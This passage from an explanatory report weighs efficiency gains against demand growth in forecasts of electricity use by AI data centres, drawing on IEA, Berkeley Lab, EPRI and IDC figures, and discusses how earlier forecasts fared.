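The Slow and Rapid cases do include that response, but probably only a small part of it. Kim and colleagues vary the electricity needed for each operation between cases but keep the other costs of computing the same. On Epoch AI's cost figures, halving the electricity lowers the price by only 3.5 per cent. At an elasticity of 0.7, use rises by 2.5 per cent and the rebound is also about 2.5 per cent. An algorithmic gain would also save chips, so the model leaves out most of the rebound it would cause.

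### The same condition applied to AI today

The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity use, from 155 TWh in 2025 to 465 TWh in 2030. If computing per watt grows by 40 per cent a year, the forecast implies that their computing will grow 16-fold, or by 74 per cent a year. Their electricity use would stay at 155 TWh if computing per watt also grew by 74 per cent a year, or if growth in computing slowed to 40 per cent.

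If demand is measured in tasks, software gains also count. According to research cited by the IEA, the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance has halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain a year. Together with better chips, that would cut the energy needed for the same work about fourfold a year. This is only a rough guide to the cost of answering requests, which the IEA estimates has fallen faster.

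Major AI companies reported that their active users tripled over the past year. If those users had kept sending the same kinds of request, a fourfold efficiency gain would have cut electricity use by a quarter. Instead, AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025. Heavier use per person, longer answers, agents, training and AI built into other services must account for the difference. For electricity use to fall, user growth would have to slow and companies would also have to stop using the savings for harder tasks.

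### How earlier forecasts turned out

The IEA says the 17 per cent rise in 2025 was in line with its 2025 report. This is a weak test, because it covers one year and the 2025 total is an estimate, made before the largest cloud companies had published their electricity use for that year.

Berkeley Lab has a somewhat longer forecasting record. In December 2024 it forecast that American data centres would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, and its new estimate of 464 TWh is near the middle of that range. Its estimate for 2024 is at the low end of the earlier range for that year. Between releases, IDC cut its forecast of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half but raised its revenue forecast. Customers are buying fewer but more powerful chips, so the lower chip count does not mean much lower electricity use.

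In 2024, EPRI forecast that data centres would use at most 9 per cent of American electricity by 2030, according to The Well News' *Study Finds Data Center Electricity Use Could Double by 2030*. Less than two years later, 9 per cent was its lowest scenario. Chips and models had kept improving, but developers had announced and started many more projects. The newer forecast could be too high, since developers may abandon some of these projects.

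Some forecasters in the 2010s failed to predict the flat years, and others wrongly expected them to last. Both groups assumed that the recent balance between efficiency and demand would continue.

Mytton distrusts the highest scenarios because companies have a strong financial reason to cut their energy costs, which he expects to have a visible effect eventually. The figures for 2026 will be an early test of the two forecasts for the United States that use similar methods. Smith and colleagues expect data centres there to use about 300 TWh in 2026, 29 per cent more than in 2025. At the average growth rate the IEA projects to 2030, they would use about 255 TWh.
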